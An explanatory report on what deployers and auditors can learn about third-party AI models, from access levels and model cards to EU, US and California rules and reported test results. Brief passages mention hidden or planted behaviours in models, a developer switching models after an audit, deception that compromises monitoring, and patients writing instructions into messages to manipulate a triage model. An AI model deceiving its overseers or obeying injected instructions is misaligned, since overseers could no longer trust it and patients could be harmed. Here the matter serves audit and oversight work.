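# What a deployer or auditor needs to know to assess an AI model it did not build

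## What does it mean to know enough about someone else's model?

Third-party assessment of an AI model means judging what the model will do, and what harm it might cause, from outside the developer, the organisation that trained it. A deployer uses the model in its own product or work. EU law calls a deployer that builds the model into its own AI system a "downstream provider". An auditor is an outside body that tests the model, or checks the developer's claims about it, and reports its findings. Deployers and auditors are both downstream parties, who must judge a model they did not build and mostly cannot look inside.

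Suppose a hospital wants a language model to sort patients' messages into urgent, routine and administrative. It buys access through an API, which lets its software send text to the model and get text back. The hospital has a contract, a published description of the model and some test scores. It has never seen the training data or the weights, which are the billions of learned numbers that determine the model's output.

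### Why the weights stay with the developer

The most obvious reason developers restrict access to a model is commercial secrecy, since a competitor with the weights has the product. Security is another reason. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a thief can run stolen weights without the developer's safeguards. Privacy law also limits who may see some training data. Even limited access can reveal information the developer wants to protect. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites attacks that extract training data through an ordinary API. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), an evaluator who also sees the model's output probabilities may be able to work out details of its size and architecture.

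These are better reasons for controlling access than for refusing it. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) describe ways to let an auditor study a model while the weights stay on the developer's servers, such as special APIs, secure rooms on the developer's premises, and confidentiality agreements like those financial auditors sign. They add that employees who change jobs may carry more secrets to competitors than auditors do. These arrangements are for auditors, though, and a deployer such as a hospital that pays per message is unlikely to be offered similar access.

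### From the model card to the developer's files

The information a downstream party might get comes in five kinds, roughly from the easiest to obtain to the hardest:

- Documents, above all the model card or system card, in which the developer describes the model, its intended uses, its test results and its limits.
- Query access, the ability to send inputs and read outputs.
- Log-probability access, which adds the model's numerical scores for possible outputs.
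- Internal access, which opens up activations (the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer), gradients (how the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly) or the weights themselves.
- Developer records: training details, internal test results, logs, code and what the staff know.

Casper and colleagues sort the same material using terms from software testing. Black-box access is the ability to query the model. Grey-box access is a limited view of its inner workings, such as log-probabilities. White-box access is full access to the model, including the ability to fine-tune it (train it further on new examples). They call access to the developer's records outside-the-box access, and a model card provides a small amount of it. This access does not include the other kinds, so someone who had all the developer's records but could not query the model could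 not test it.

Casper and colleagues argue that a model has far too many possible inputs for an auditor to test them all. An auditor who can only query the model has to guess which inputs matter, and will miss failures that nobody thought to look for. Gradients replace some of the guessing with a directed search, which many black-box attacks approximate slowly. Fine-tuning on a few examples can bring back abilities that the developer had trained the model to withhold. Auditors can also use the developer's records to find where it took shortcuts, and so decide where to test. Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditor had, and that internal access and records allow much more scrutiny than queries do. When Google lobbied on the EU's draft AI Act in 2021, it maintained that there would always be better ways to verify a system than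 direct access to its source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. Their own case, though, is a survey of techniques, which shows what becomes possible with more access. Measuring how much more an auditor then finds takes experiments, and Goyal and colleagues found that the amount varies with the audit question.

Later papers use the same terms but define them differently. Fine-tuning on an auditor's own data is white-box access for Casper and colleagues but grey-box for Charnock and colleagues. Access to the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, is black-box for Charnock and colleagues but grey-box in the glossary of Brundage and colleagues, who also count access to training data as white-box. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, depart furthest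 from the original scheme. They use "grey-box" for access to what a deployer holds, such as logs and prompts, with no view inside the model. Two "grey-box" audits may therefore share almost no types of evidence, so a reader needs a list of what the auditor could see and do, and how much time they had. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, had a week or less, while the EU's code of practice for such models suggests at least 20 working days.

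The information a deployer already has deserves more attention than it usually gets. A deployer writes the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede each user's text), keeps the logs, knows its users and decides which tools the model may use. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can trace the logs, the prompts and the documents the assistant retrieved, while the developer can check whether someone poisoned the training data. A regulator who sees only outputs has to infer the cause, with less confidence than either. Knowing how a model is deployed also helps to predict its behaviour. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) favour deeper access in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, but they concede that one model can behave very differently from one application to the next.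 The hospital has years of real messages and knows how the cases turned out, which an auditor would not know even with access to the weights.

### A working definition of "enough"

Whether an assessor knows enough about a model depends on the claim being assessed. The information is enough if the answer would be the same, within a stated error, for every model consistent with that information.

Suppose models A and B have identical cards and both score 90% on a benchmark (a fixed, shared test) of patient messages, one in ten of which is in a regional dialect. Model A sorts 90% of messages correctly in both the standard language and the dialect. Model B gets 92% right in the standard language and 72% in the dialect, which also averages to 90%. The card and the score are enough to show that a model gets 90% on this benchmark, but not that it serves dialect speakers as well as everyone else,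 and the hospital cannot tell which model it has bought. If four in ten of the hospital's patients write in dialect, B's overall accuracy also drops to 84%, while A's stays at 90%.

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models' answers question by question on MMLU-Pro, a test of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. Models with comparable accuracy disagreed on 16% to 66% of the questions; among those scoring above 60%, the range was 16% to 38%. The maximum possible disagreement shrinks as scores rise (two models that are each 95% accurate can differ on at most 10% of questions), but for a hospital, that 10% may include most of the cases that cause problems.

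*Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) is closer to the dialect case. It used a language model to retell 1,000 medical exam cases in a clinician's voice and in two patients' voices, one marked by money worries and one by family and tradition, and tested 12 open models on them. Average accuracy fell from 63.5% in the clinical voice to 54.6% and 53.1% in the patients' voices, which is 26% more errors on average from the same facts. For example, where the clinical version of one dementia case has "no hallucinations", the patient says "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and most of the models then chose a dementia known for hallucinations. The loss in the worse of the two patient voices ranged from 7 to 16 points across models, and neither a model's size nor medical training reliably predicted a small loss. The patients' versions were also longer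 and generated with a more random setting, so voice may not be the whole cause. Because the tested models were small, a hospital with a much larger model can treat the study as evidence that such gaps exist, but would need to measure their size in its own model.

*Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) reports a related effect in a production model. When the same clinical content was presented in different languages, the model's advice on how urgently to seek care changed, apparently because it inferred the patient's country from the language. The suggested remedy is to state the patient's location in the system prompt, which a deployer can do without anyone's permission.

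*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) contains an earlier, formal version of this definition. The auditor knows only that the company's model belongs to a class H of models, and wants to estimate some property μ, in this case the difference between two groups in the share of favourable decisions. Each answer from the model rules out the members of H that would have answered differently, leaving a smaller set V. Once the largest and smallest values of μ in V are within 2ε of each other, the auditor can stop and report their midpoint, which is wrong by at most ε. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) applies the idea to language models. It uses smaller stand-in models that reproduce the scores seen so far within a tolerance, and the range of possible fairness values narrows as the auditor makes more queries.

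How much each answer reveals depends on how large H is. If H contains every conceivable model, each answer is informative only about the input that produced it. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that in this case no method of choosing queries beats picking them at random. A large language model is flexible enough that the hospital should assume something close to this case, and then the definition, read literally, could be met only by trying every input.

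Random sampling lets the hospital estimate the model's error rate on dialect messages. If it draws about 740 of these messages at random from its own inbox and its nurses label them, the measured error rate will be within five percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence, by a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality, which Yan and Zhang also use). Model B could still look like model A on such a sample, but this is extremely unlikely. So "compatible" has to mean that the model would not make the observed evidence extremely improbable. The estimate also assumes that the sample resembles future messages and that the model stays the same.

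### Four kinds of claim

A deployer is best placed to assess claims about a model's average performance in a given use. This requires query access, representative inputs and someone to mark the answers. The deployer can assess the performance gap between dialect speakers and others in the same way, since it is a difference between two averages.

Rare failures are harder to find by testing. Suppose the model badly misreads one message in 10,000. A random test of 2,000 messages has an 82% chance of containing no such case, yet a hospital that receives 500 messages a day would see one about every three weeks. An auditor who can only query the model can find failures but cannot rule them out, which is why Casper and colleagues put so much weight on gradients and other means of directed search.

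A hidden behaviour is a tendency that a model does not disclose when asked. Someone may have planted it, for example as a response to a trigger phrase, or it may be an accident of training. A larger random sample helps little if the tendency appears only in conditions that the sample lacks. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. With queries, the auditor can collect conversations and look for pandering. With internal access, the auditor can test whether a classifier can detect the user's politics in the model's activations. If no classifier can, that is stronger evidence against pandering than any number of conversations without it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for this are still imperfect.

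Claims about the developer's own conduct are of a different type. They include whether it ran the tests as described, whether it left out bad results, and whether it trains on customers' messages. An assessor can't verify these claims from the model's weights, and can do so from its outputs only by luck. Verifying them requires the developer's records, or an auditor who has seen those records.

### When the developer may be wrong, or lying

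Suppose the hospital reads in its model card that the model sorts dialect messages with 91% accuracy. If the developer is honest and competent, the hospital can rule out model B. If the developer is honest but careless, it may have tested a different version or used messages the model had already seen in training, so the hospital can't rule out B until it learns how the test was done. If the developer is dishonest, the claim alone rules out nothing, because the developer would have made it about B as well.

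Brundage and colleagues build this distinction into four proposed AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading developers:

| Level | Typical work | What still escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks or months; API access to several versions, a few internal documents | Abilities that only skilled elicitation brings out; gaps between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months; some internal access, log samples, staff interviews, repeats of some internal tests | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud |
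| 3 | Years; white-box access and continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous checks down to the hardware | Wholly new methods of evasion |

At level 1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, and even at level 2 they assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 was very difficult and level 4 infeasible. They guessed, with much uncertainty, that a level 1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000. A hospital will not commission one, and if it reads an audit that someone else commissioned, it should expect much more protection against the developer's mistakes than against the developer's lies.

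Dishonesty also undermines tests that the downstream party runs itself. Yan and Zhang consider a company that passes an audit and then switches to another model that gives the same answers to every question the auditor asked. In their example, the auditor has seen a random half of one group's cases. The company can move the measured gap between groups by as much as 50 percentage points by changing only its answers on the unseen half. Random sampling is therefore a weak defence against this switch, but Godinot and colleagues proved that no other method beats it for very flexible models.

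### What the hospital has to ask

The hospital's own tolerance for error comes first, because the definition of "enough" needs a stated error and nobody else can supply it. Before launch the hospital should be able to answer these:

- How many urgent messages per thousand may the system mark as routine, given how soon a nurse will read the routine pile anyway?
- How many does it mark that way on the hospital's own messages, with the hospital's own prompt?
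- Is the figure worse for patients who write in dialect, in a second language or at great length?
- Which unusual messages go badly wrong, such as a request for a repeat prescription that mentions chest pain in its last line?
- Can a patient move up the queue by writing instructions to the model into the message?
- Does the model have any tendency that would appear only after launch, when its inputs no longer look like a test?
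- Did the developer run its published tests on the version the hospital will get, and will it give notice before changing that version?
- Does the developer store patients' messages or train on them?
- If the developer is wrong about any of this, how would the hospital find out?

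## What do model cards and required documents tell a deployer?

The easiest way for the hospital to start answering its questions is to read what the developer has already written. Developers have a common format for this, the model card, and several governments now require similar documents.

### The original model card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted every released model to come with a page or two in nine parts:

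- Model details: who built it, when, which version, what type of model, and under what licence.
- Intended use: the uses and users the developer had in mind, and the uses it advises against.
- Factors: the groups of people, instruments and conditions across which performance may vary.
- Metrics: how the developer measured performance, and why it chose those measures.
- Evaluation data: what the developer tested the model on.
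- Training data: the same details for the data it learned from, where the developer can share them.
- Quantitative analyses: the results, broken down by the factors above.
- Ethical considerations.
- Caveats and recommendations.

The main novelty of model cards was the breakdown of results by group. A year before the model card paper, Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The worst misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The model card paper, which Gebru co-wrote, asks for results on each group separately and on groups in combination. Suppose a program is used on equal numbers of darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men, and it errs on 35% of the first group and 1% of each of the others. Its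 error rate is 9.5% overall and 18% for all women, so only the combined breakdown shows the 35%.

A card of this kind would let the hospital tell model A from model B if the developer had chosen dialect as a factor. This was easier in 2019. The paper's two sample cards describe narrow classifiers, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that scores online comments for toxicity. A developer can think through who will use a single-task model and where it might go wrong. A general language model has thousands of uses, and its developer is unlikely to have tested it on patients' messages in one region's dialect. The system cards that the largest developers now publish can exceed a hundred pages and still lack the breakdown a given deployer needs.

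Mitchell and colleagues also conceded that a card's reliability depends on the people who write it. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise the format tightly enough to prevent misleading results.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act makes part of this a legal duty. The developer of a general-purpose model, one that can do many tasks and go into many products, must document it for downstream providers. That includes the hospital if it builds its sorting tool on the developer's API. If the hospital buys a finished tool instead, the documents go to the vendor, and the hospital has to ask for them.

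The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum contents:

| Item | What the hospital could learn from it |
|---|---|
| 1(a) Intended tasks, and the kinds of AI system the model can go into | Whether the developer had anything like medical sorting in mind |
| 1(b) Acceptable use policies | Whether the developer forbids the use |
| 1(c) Release date and methods of distribution | How old the model is and how to get it |
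| 1(d) Interaction with outside hardware or software | What the model can be connected to |
| 1(e) Versions of relevant software | Whether it fits the hospital's systems |
| 1(f) Architecture and number of parameters | Its rough size, which is a poor guide to its errors |
| 1(g) Type and format of inputs and outputs | Whether it accepts a photograph of a rash |
| 1(h) Licence | What the hospital may do with it |
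| 2(a) Technical means of integration | What its engineers will need |
| 2(b) Format and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Whether a long exchange with a patient fits |
| 2(c) Training, testing and validation data: type, provenance and curation | Roughly where the data came from |

The list has no item for test results, error rates, differences between groups or known failures. Item 2(c) covers the data used for testing, so the hospital could learn what kind of data the developer tested on without learning how well the model did.

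One reply to this complaint is that the list is only a minimum. The Act also says the documents must give downstream providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, which a document without any results seems unlikely to do. But a developer under time pressure will probably still fill in only the eleven listed items, because they are more specific than the general duty.

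The EU makes whoever builds the finished system, rather than the model's developer, responsible for reporting accuracy. For uses that the Act classes as high-risk, which include emergency patient triage, the builder must supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it becomes dangerous and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. This is sensible because error rates depend so much on the use. But a hospital that builds its own tool has to produce those figures itself, from a model whose developer did not have to supply any. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems have also been postponed to 2 December 2027, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

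The Act does require evaluation results from the developers of the most powerful models, those it classes as posing "systemic risk". The results go into the file that the developer keeps for the AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose models. A downstream provider has no right to see that file.

### What the Code of Practice adds

In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can sign to show how they meet these duties. Its *Transparency Chapter* commits signatories to keep their documentation up to date as the model changes, and to keep old versions for ten years after the model goes on sale. The chapter comes with a template, the *Model Documentation Form*, which marks whether each field is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Developers should give downstream providers their information without being asked, but the authorities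 get theirs only on request.

Downstream providers learn the model's name and versions, release dates, size limits for inputs and outputs, use policy, intended uses, how to integrate it, and which earlier model, if any, it was built from. They get less detail than the authorities on several other points. The AI Office can obtain the number of parameters to two significant figures, while a downstream provider gets one of eight ranges, such as 100 to 500 billion. Downstream providers see the origin of the training data only as ticked categories, such as web crawling, user data and synthetic data, along with a general description of how the developer processed the data.

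The hospital would want several fields that the form reserves for the authorities. One describes the scope of the training, testing and validation data, including its languages, geography and subject areas. Another describes what the developer did about biases in the data, and a third explains the training process and what the model is designed to optimise for. If the developer listed only the standard language, the hospital would have a good reason to test the model on the dialect first, though none of these fields would give an error rate for dialect speakers. The form has no field for test results in any of its three columns.

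The more valuable part of the Code covers requests for more information. A developer that has signed promises to provide additional information on request, as far as a downstream provider needs it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations for its own system or to comply with the Act. The developer must respond within a reasonable time, and within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances. The hospital could use this to ask for results by language, known failures on medical text, and the exact version tested. The developer can still withhold trade secrets, and the two sides may well disagree about what the hospital needs.

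The commitments in the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) apply only to developers that signed it. When the Code opened for signature in 2025, Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The commitments also exclude models released under a free and open-source licence, unless they pose systemic risk. Even for signatories, the chapter's objectives state that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

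### Who checks the documents

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but nobody could enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

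On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's 2 December article, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative and takes the requests as a sign that the period of preparation is over. The Office has also opened a channel where downstream providers can report poor technical documentation, among other problems, so a hospital that receives an empty form can now report it.

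These powers don't guarantee that anyone has checked a given document. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The unit can examine a few important models closely, but it cannot check every claim in every developer's file. The threat of a fine probably protects the hospital more than any inspection does, because a false statement could cost the developer money if someone discovers it.

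### Two sectors that asked for more

US health regulators required much more than the EU's list does. Since January 2025, makers of certified health records software have had to show users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply, such as a sepsis alert. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), a blog post on medicine and AI, summarises them: who built and funded the tool, the intended patients, known risks, training data, validation, performance (including accuracy and fairness), and maintenance plans. The California Attorney General's Office (2026), in a February letter, compared the attributes to a nutrition label.

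This rule remains in force for about three more weeks. On 28 October 2026 the agency that wrote it, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), published a deregulatory rule that takes effect on 28 December. GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, confirms the date. The new rule drops the attributes. It also drops developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools and to keep the information current (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The agency had first proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and removed only 14, but it still went ahead with dropping the model cards.

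ONC's argument is worth considering because it applies to documents in general. At the proposal stage, the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Nonalgorithmic reports that the agency's final reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and anti-discrimination law. A large majority of commenters opposed the change. Some replied that the cards were mainly for the committees that decide which tools a hospital buys, not for clinicians treating patients.

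The commenters' argument is more persuasive, because a card can protect patients even if their clinicians never open it, as long as the purchasing committee has read it. The agency's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers the whole rule, not just the cards, so it does not settle the matter.

The attributes applied only to tools that came with certified records software, so a hospital that built its own tool on a developer's API did not receive them. The rule also let developers mark some attributes, including external validation, as unavailable. A buyer who saw external validation marked unavailable at least knew that no one had shown the tool to work outside the place where it was built.

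Banks have an older tradition of judging models they did not build. In 2011 two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on the risks of relying on models. They told banks to expect vendors to provide evidence of how a model was developed, test results showing that it worked as intended, and a clear statement of its limitations and of where its use might be problematic. If a vendor withheld code or other details, the bank was to rely more on its own tests, such as varying the inputs to see how the outputs changed and comparing the results with those of other models. Banks were also to keep monitoring the model on their own outcomes and to plan in case the vendor withdrew it.

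Supervisors revise such guidance, so a bank should check the current text before relying on the 2011 wording. Whether or not the wording has changed, the principle is useful to a hospital: validation starts with the vendor's documents, and the buyer is responsible for the rest.

### California's transparency reports

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold meant to include only the largest models. Before or when it releases such a model, the developer must publish a transparency report with the release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. The developer can include this information in its model card.

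Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It allows redactions to protect trade secrets and security.

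SB 53 requires developers to publish test results about biological weapons and large cyberattacks. But a model that marks too many urgent patient messages as routine can harm many patients, one at a time, without coming near the law's threshold for catastrophic risk.

The five sets of requirements differ most in the results they call for:

| | Training data | Test results | Results by group | Known limits |
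|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card (2019 proposal) | Yes, where possible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU, Annex XII | Type, provenance, curation | No | No | Not itemised |
| US health attributes (until 28 December 2026) | Yes | Yes | Fairness measures | Yes |
| US bank guidance (2011) | Evidence of development | Yes | Not specified | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | No | Catastrophic risks only, large developers | No | Restrictions on use |

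### What developers actually publish

The broadest measure of disclosure is an annual index of the companies that build general-purpose models. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator defines a piece of information, such as the sources of licensed data or the policy on deleting users' data, and what counts as disclosing it. Companies earn points for disclosing the facts, whether those facts are good or bad. The researchers asked companies to report on themselves. Seven did, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, by hand.

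The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle group, which averaged 36.

The fall from 58 to 40 is an imprecise measure of growing secrecy because the index itself changed. For 2025, the team rewrote many of the indicators, asking more about how companies acquire data and what happens after release. It also added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, none of which reached the top group. The rise in 2024 had also come partly from a change of method, since companies could earn points that year for facts they first published in their reports to the index. Still, some of the decline is real. In 2024, AI21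 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Individual companies' scores also fell by very different amounts, from 2 points at Amazon to 29 at Meta and 37 at Mistral, which harder questions alone cannot easily explain.

The details matter more to a deployer than the average score. Companies commonly published evaluations of their models, but often described the methods in too little detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, which affects how a deployer should read any reported test score. Companies that sold mainly to businesses were much more open than those that sold to consumers, and the top three all sold mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency scores mostly reflect how much priority a company gives to transparency. This is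 encouraging for buyers because it suggests that companies chose not to publish much of the missing information, and that a large enough customer could ask for it.

Smaller developers leave different gaps. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform where anyone can publish a model. Most of the heavily downloaded models had a card. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and most often left out the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. The team then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and found a moderate association with more downloads. This suggests that users notice documentation, but downloads don't measure whether it helps them choose well.

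### How far a document can take the hospital

Documents are useful for ruling models out. A hospital that wants a model to triage patient messages can reject one without testing it if the use policy forbids medical triage or the input limit is too short for some patients' messages. If developers all answer the same questions, the hospital can screen ten models as easily as one, which is the best argument for a standard form.

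Model cards and required documents are much less useful for telling apart the models that remain. For example, a developer could build models A and B from the same kinds of data, with the only difference being that A gets more dialect text in its final stage of training. Every field that a downstream provider receives on the EU form could then be complete, true and identical for both models.

No one routinely verifies the claims in these documents either. This matters less for the maximum input length, which the hospital can check in a minute, or for the licence, which the developer has little reason to lie about. A claim that the model performs equally well for all groups is harder to check and more tempting to exaggerate. For a claim about the developer's own conduct, such as that it does not train on patients' messages, the hospital needs a contract with consequences for breaking it.

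Nonalgorithmic recommends that US hospitals about to lose the source attributes write the 31 items into the purchase agreement and require them again with every update of the model. The post also advises hospitals to keep their own record of how often staff override a tool, and gives an example from Medicare, the US public insurer for older people. In a pilot in Texas, software approved 62% of requests for treatment, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the software had not. The software may have referred some of these to clinicians because it was unsure, so the figure is not an error rate. But it describes the tool's use on real patients, and is available only because someone recorded the decisions.

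A contract or a request under the EU Code works best when the questions are narrow. "Please describe the model's limitations" can be answered with a paragraph that would fit any model. The hospital would do better to ask for the error rate on medical text for each language variety the developer has tested, the number of examples behind each figure, and the version of the model that produced it. The developer may well reply that it has never tested the dialect. That answer is still useful, because the hospital then knows that nobody has the error rate and that it will have to label its own 740 messages to get it.

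## When can a deployer rely on reported test results?

Suppose the hospital asks for results on medical text, and the developer replies that the model sorted 91% of patients' messages correctly. That figure describes one version of the model, tested on one set of messages under conditions the developer chose. Before relying on the figure, the hospital has to learn what those conditions were and judge whether its own differ in ways that would change the result. The developer can help by describing the test conditions more fully, but the hospital has to make the comparison itself, and it can get this wrong even when the report is complete.

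### What has to come with a score

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up a checklist of 28 things that a developer should report about tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. They revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Each criterion has a minimum, which earns half a point, and a fuller version, which earns a whole one. Little in the checklist is peculiar to weapons, and McCaslin and colleagues expect that others could extend it to fields such as cybersecurity fairly easily. Contamination and the tester's identity have no criterion of their own. With those two added, a list for the hospital's 91% would look like this:

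- The exact version of the model. Developers sometimes test a version from before the release. STREAM asks them to say so, and to estimate how far its abilities differ from those of the version they sell.
- Which safeguards were on. A model that refuses to answer gets no marks, so safeguards can hide what it is able to do. Some models have scored higher with safeguards than without, though, so a reader can't assume which way the effect goes.
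- The tools and the prompt. A model that could search a medical database during the test may do worse in a hospital that gives it none.
- Elicitation, the effort the testers made to bring out the most the model can do. A low score after one afternoon's work may say more about the afternoon than about the model.
- How many questions there were, how many attempts the model had at each, and which attempts counted. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, a model with three attempts gets at least one right 87.5% of the time.
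- The uncertainty in the score. On a test of 33 questions, one lucky guess adds three percentage points.
- The grading: who marked the answers, by what rules, and how often the markers agreed. Developers sometimes use another model as the marker, and some models give higher marks to answers from their own family.
- Any check for contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, which inflates scores.
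- Who ran the test, who paid them, and what access they had.

The effort of writing this down is a poor reason to leave it out, since McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for the criteria and found that a few sentences were enough for many of them. Secrecy is a better reason when the test concerns weapons. STREAM therefore lets a developer withhold a dangerous detail from the public if it shares the detail with an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body confirms the point in the report. A developer that considers its triage test commercially sensitive could do the same.

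STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting. A badly designed test could earn full marks if the developer described it candidly, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. A complete report on a bad test is still useful to the hospital because it reveals the test's flaws. If the developer says that it tested the model on 60 messages written by its own engineers, the hospital knows to disregard the 91%.

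### What published reports leave out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They picked companies that already disclosed more than most. Two analysts usually marked each test separately, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

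Of the 23 applicable criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. The reporting on any single test met a much smaller share. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for another test. Anthropic's report reached 11 of 23 at best, and Google DeepMind's 5 of 19. Each company also left out details that another included. On one virology test, for example, Google DeepMind gave the margin of error but not the human experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but not the margin of error.

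No report gave a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, or a statement of what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. The missing elicitation details probably make the results hardest for an outsider to interpret. If the model didn't cheat, a high score shows that it can do the task, regardless of how the testers got that score. But a low score shows that the model can't do the task only if the testers tried hard to get a high one, and the reader can't tell whether they did.

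The virology test also shows how much the question format can matter. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks the single correct answer from several, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation that designed the test, later ran both models in a harder format, in which the model must find every correct answer and no others. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores in the easier format had probably reached their ceiling. This was not concealment, because OpenAI had stated the format in its report and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. But a reader who did not know about the harder format would have concluded that the new model had made no progress in virology.

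Reed and colleagues found a similar problem with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google DeepMind compared only with earlier Gemini models. When they added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six. For the hospital, the equivalent comparison is with its own triage nurses. A score of 91% is excellent if two experienced nurses agree with each other on 90% of messages, but worrying if they agree on 99%.

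All of this describes reports published before STREAM existed, so it can't tell us whether developers have since improved.

A report by an outside tester can have gaps too. *Audit Cards* (Staufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for every type of assessment. It covers the auditor's identity, the scope and method of the evaluation, the resources and access the auditor had, what protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the result. Most of the existing evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined omitted important context, such as the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the type of access they had to the model. The hospital needs both STREAM, to help it judge whether a test was good, and an audit card, to help it judge whether the tester was free to report a bad result. If the developer chose and paid the auditor and gave it three days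 of access, the auditor might run a sound test and still miss a great deal.

### A test with its conditions stated

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) describes what two OpenAI models did to Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The institute, a government research body, built the network over five months with help from a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, it contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find, so the institute could not be sure in advance that there was any way in.

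GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the median time and cost as 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

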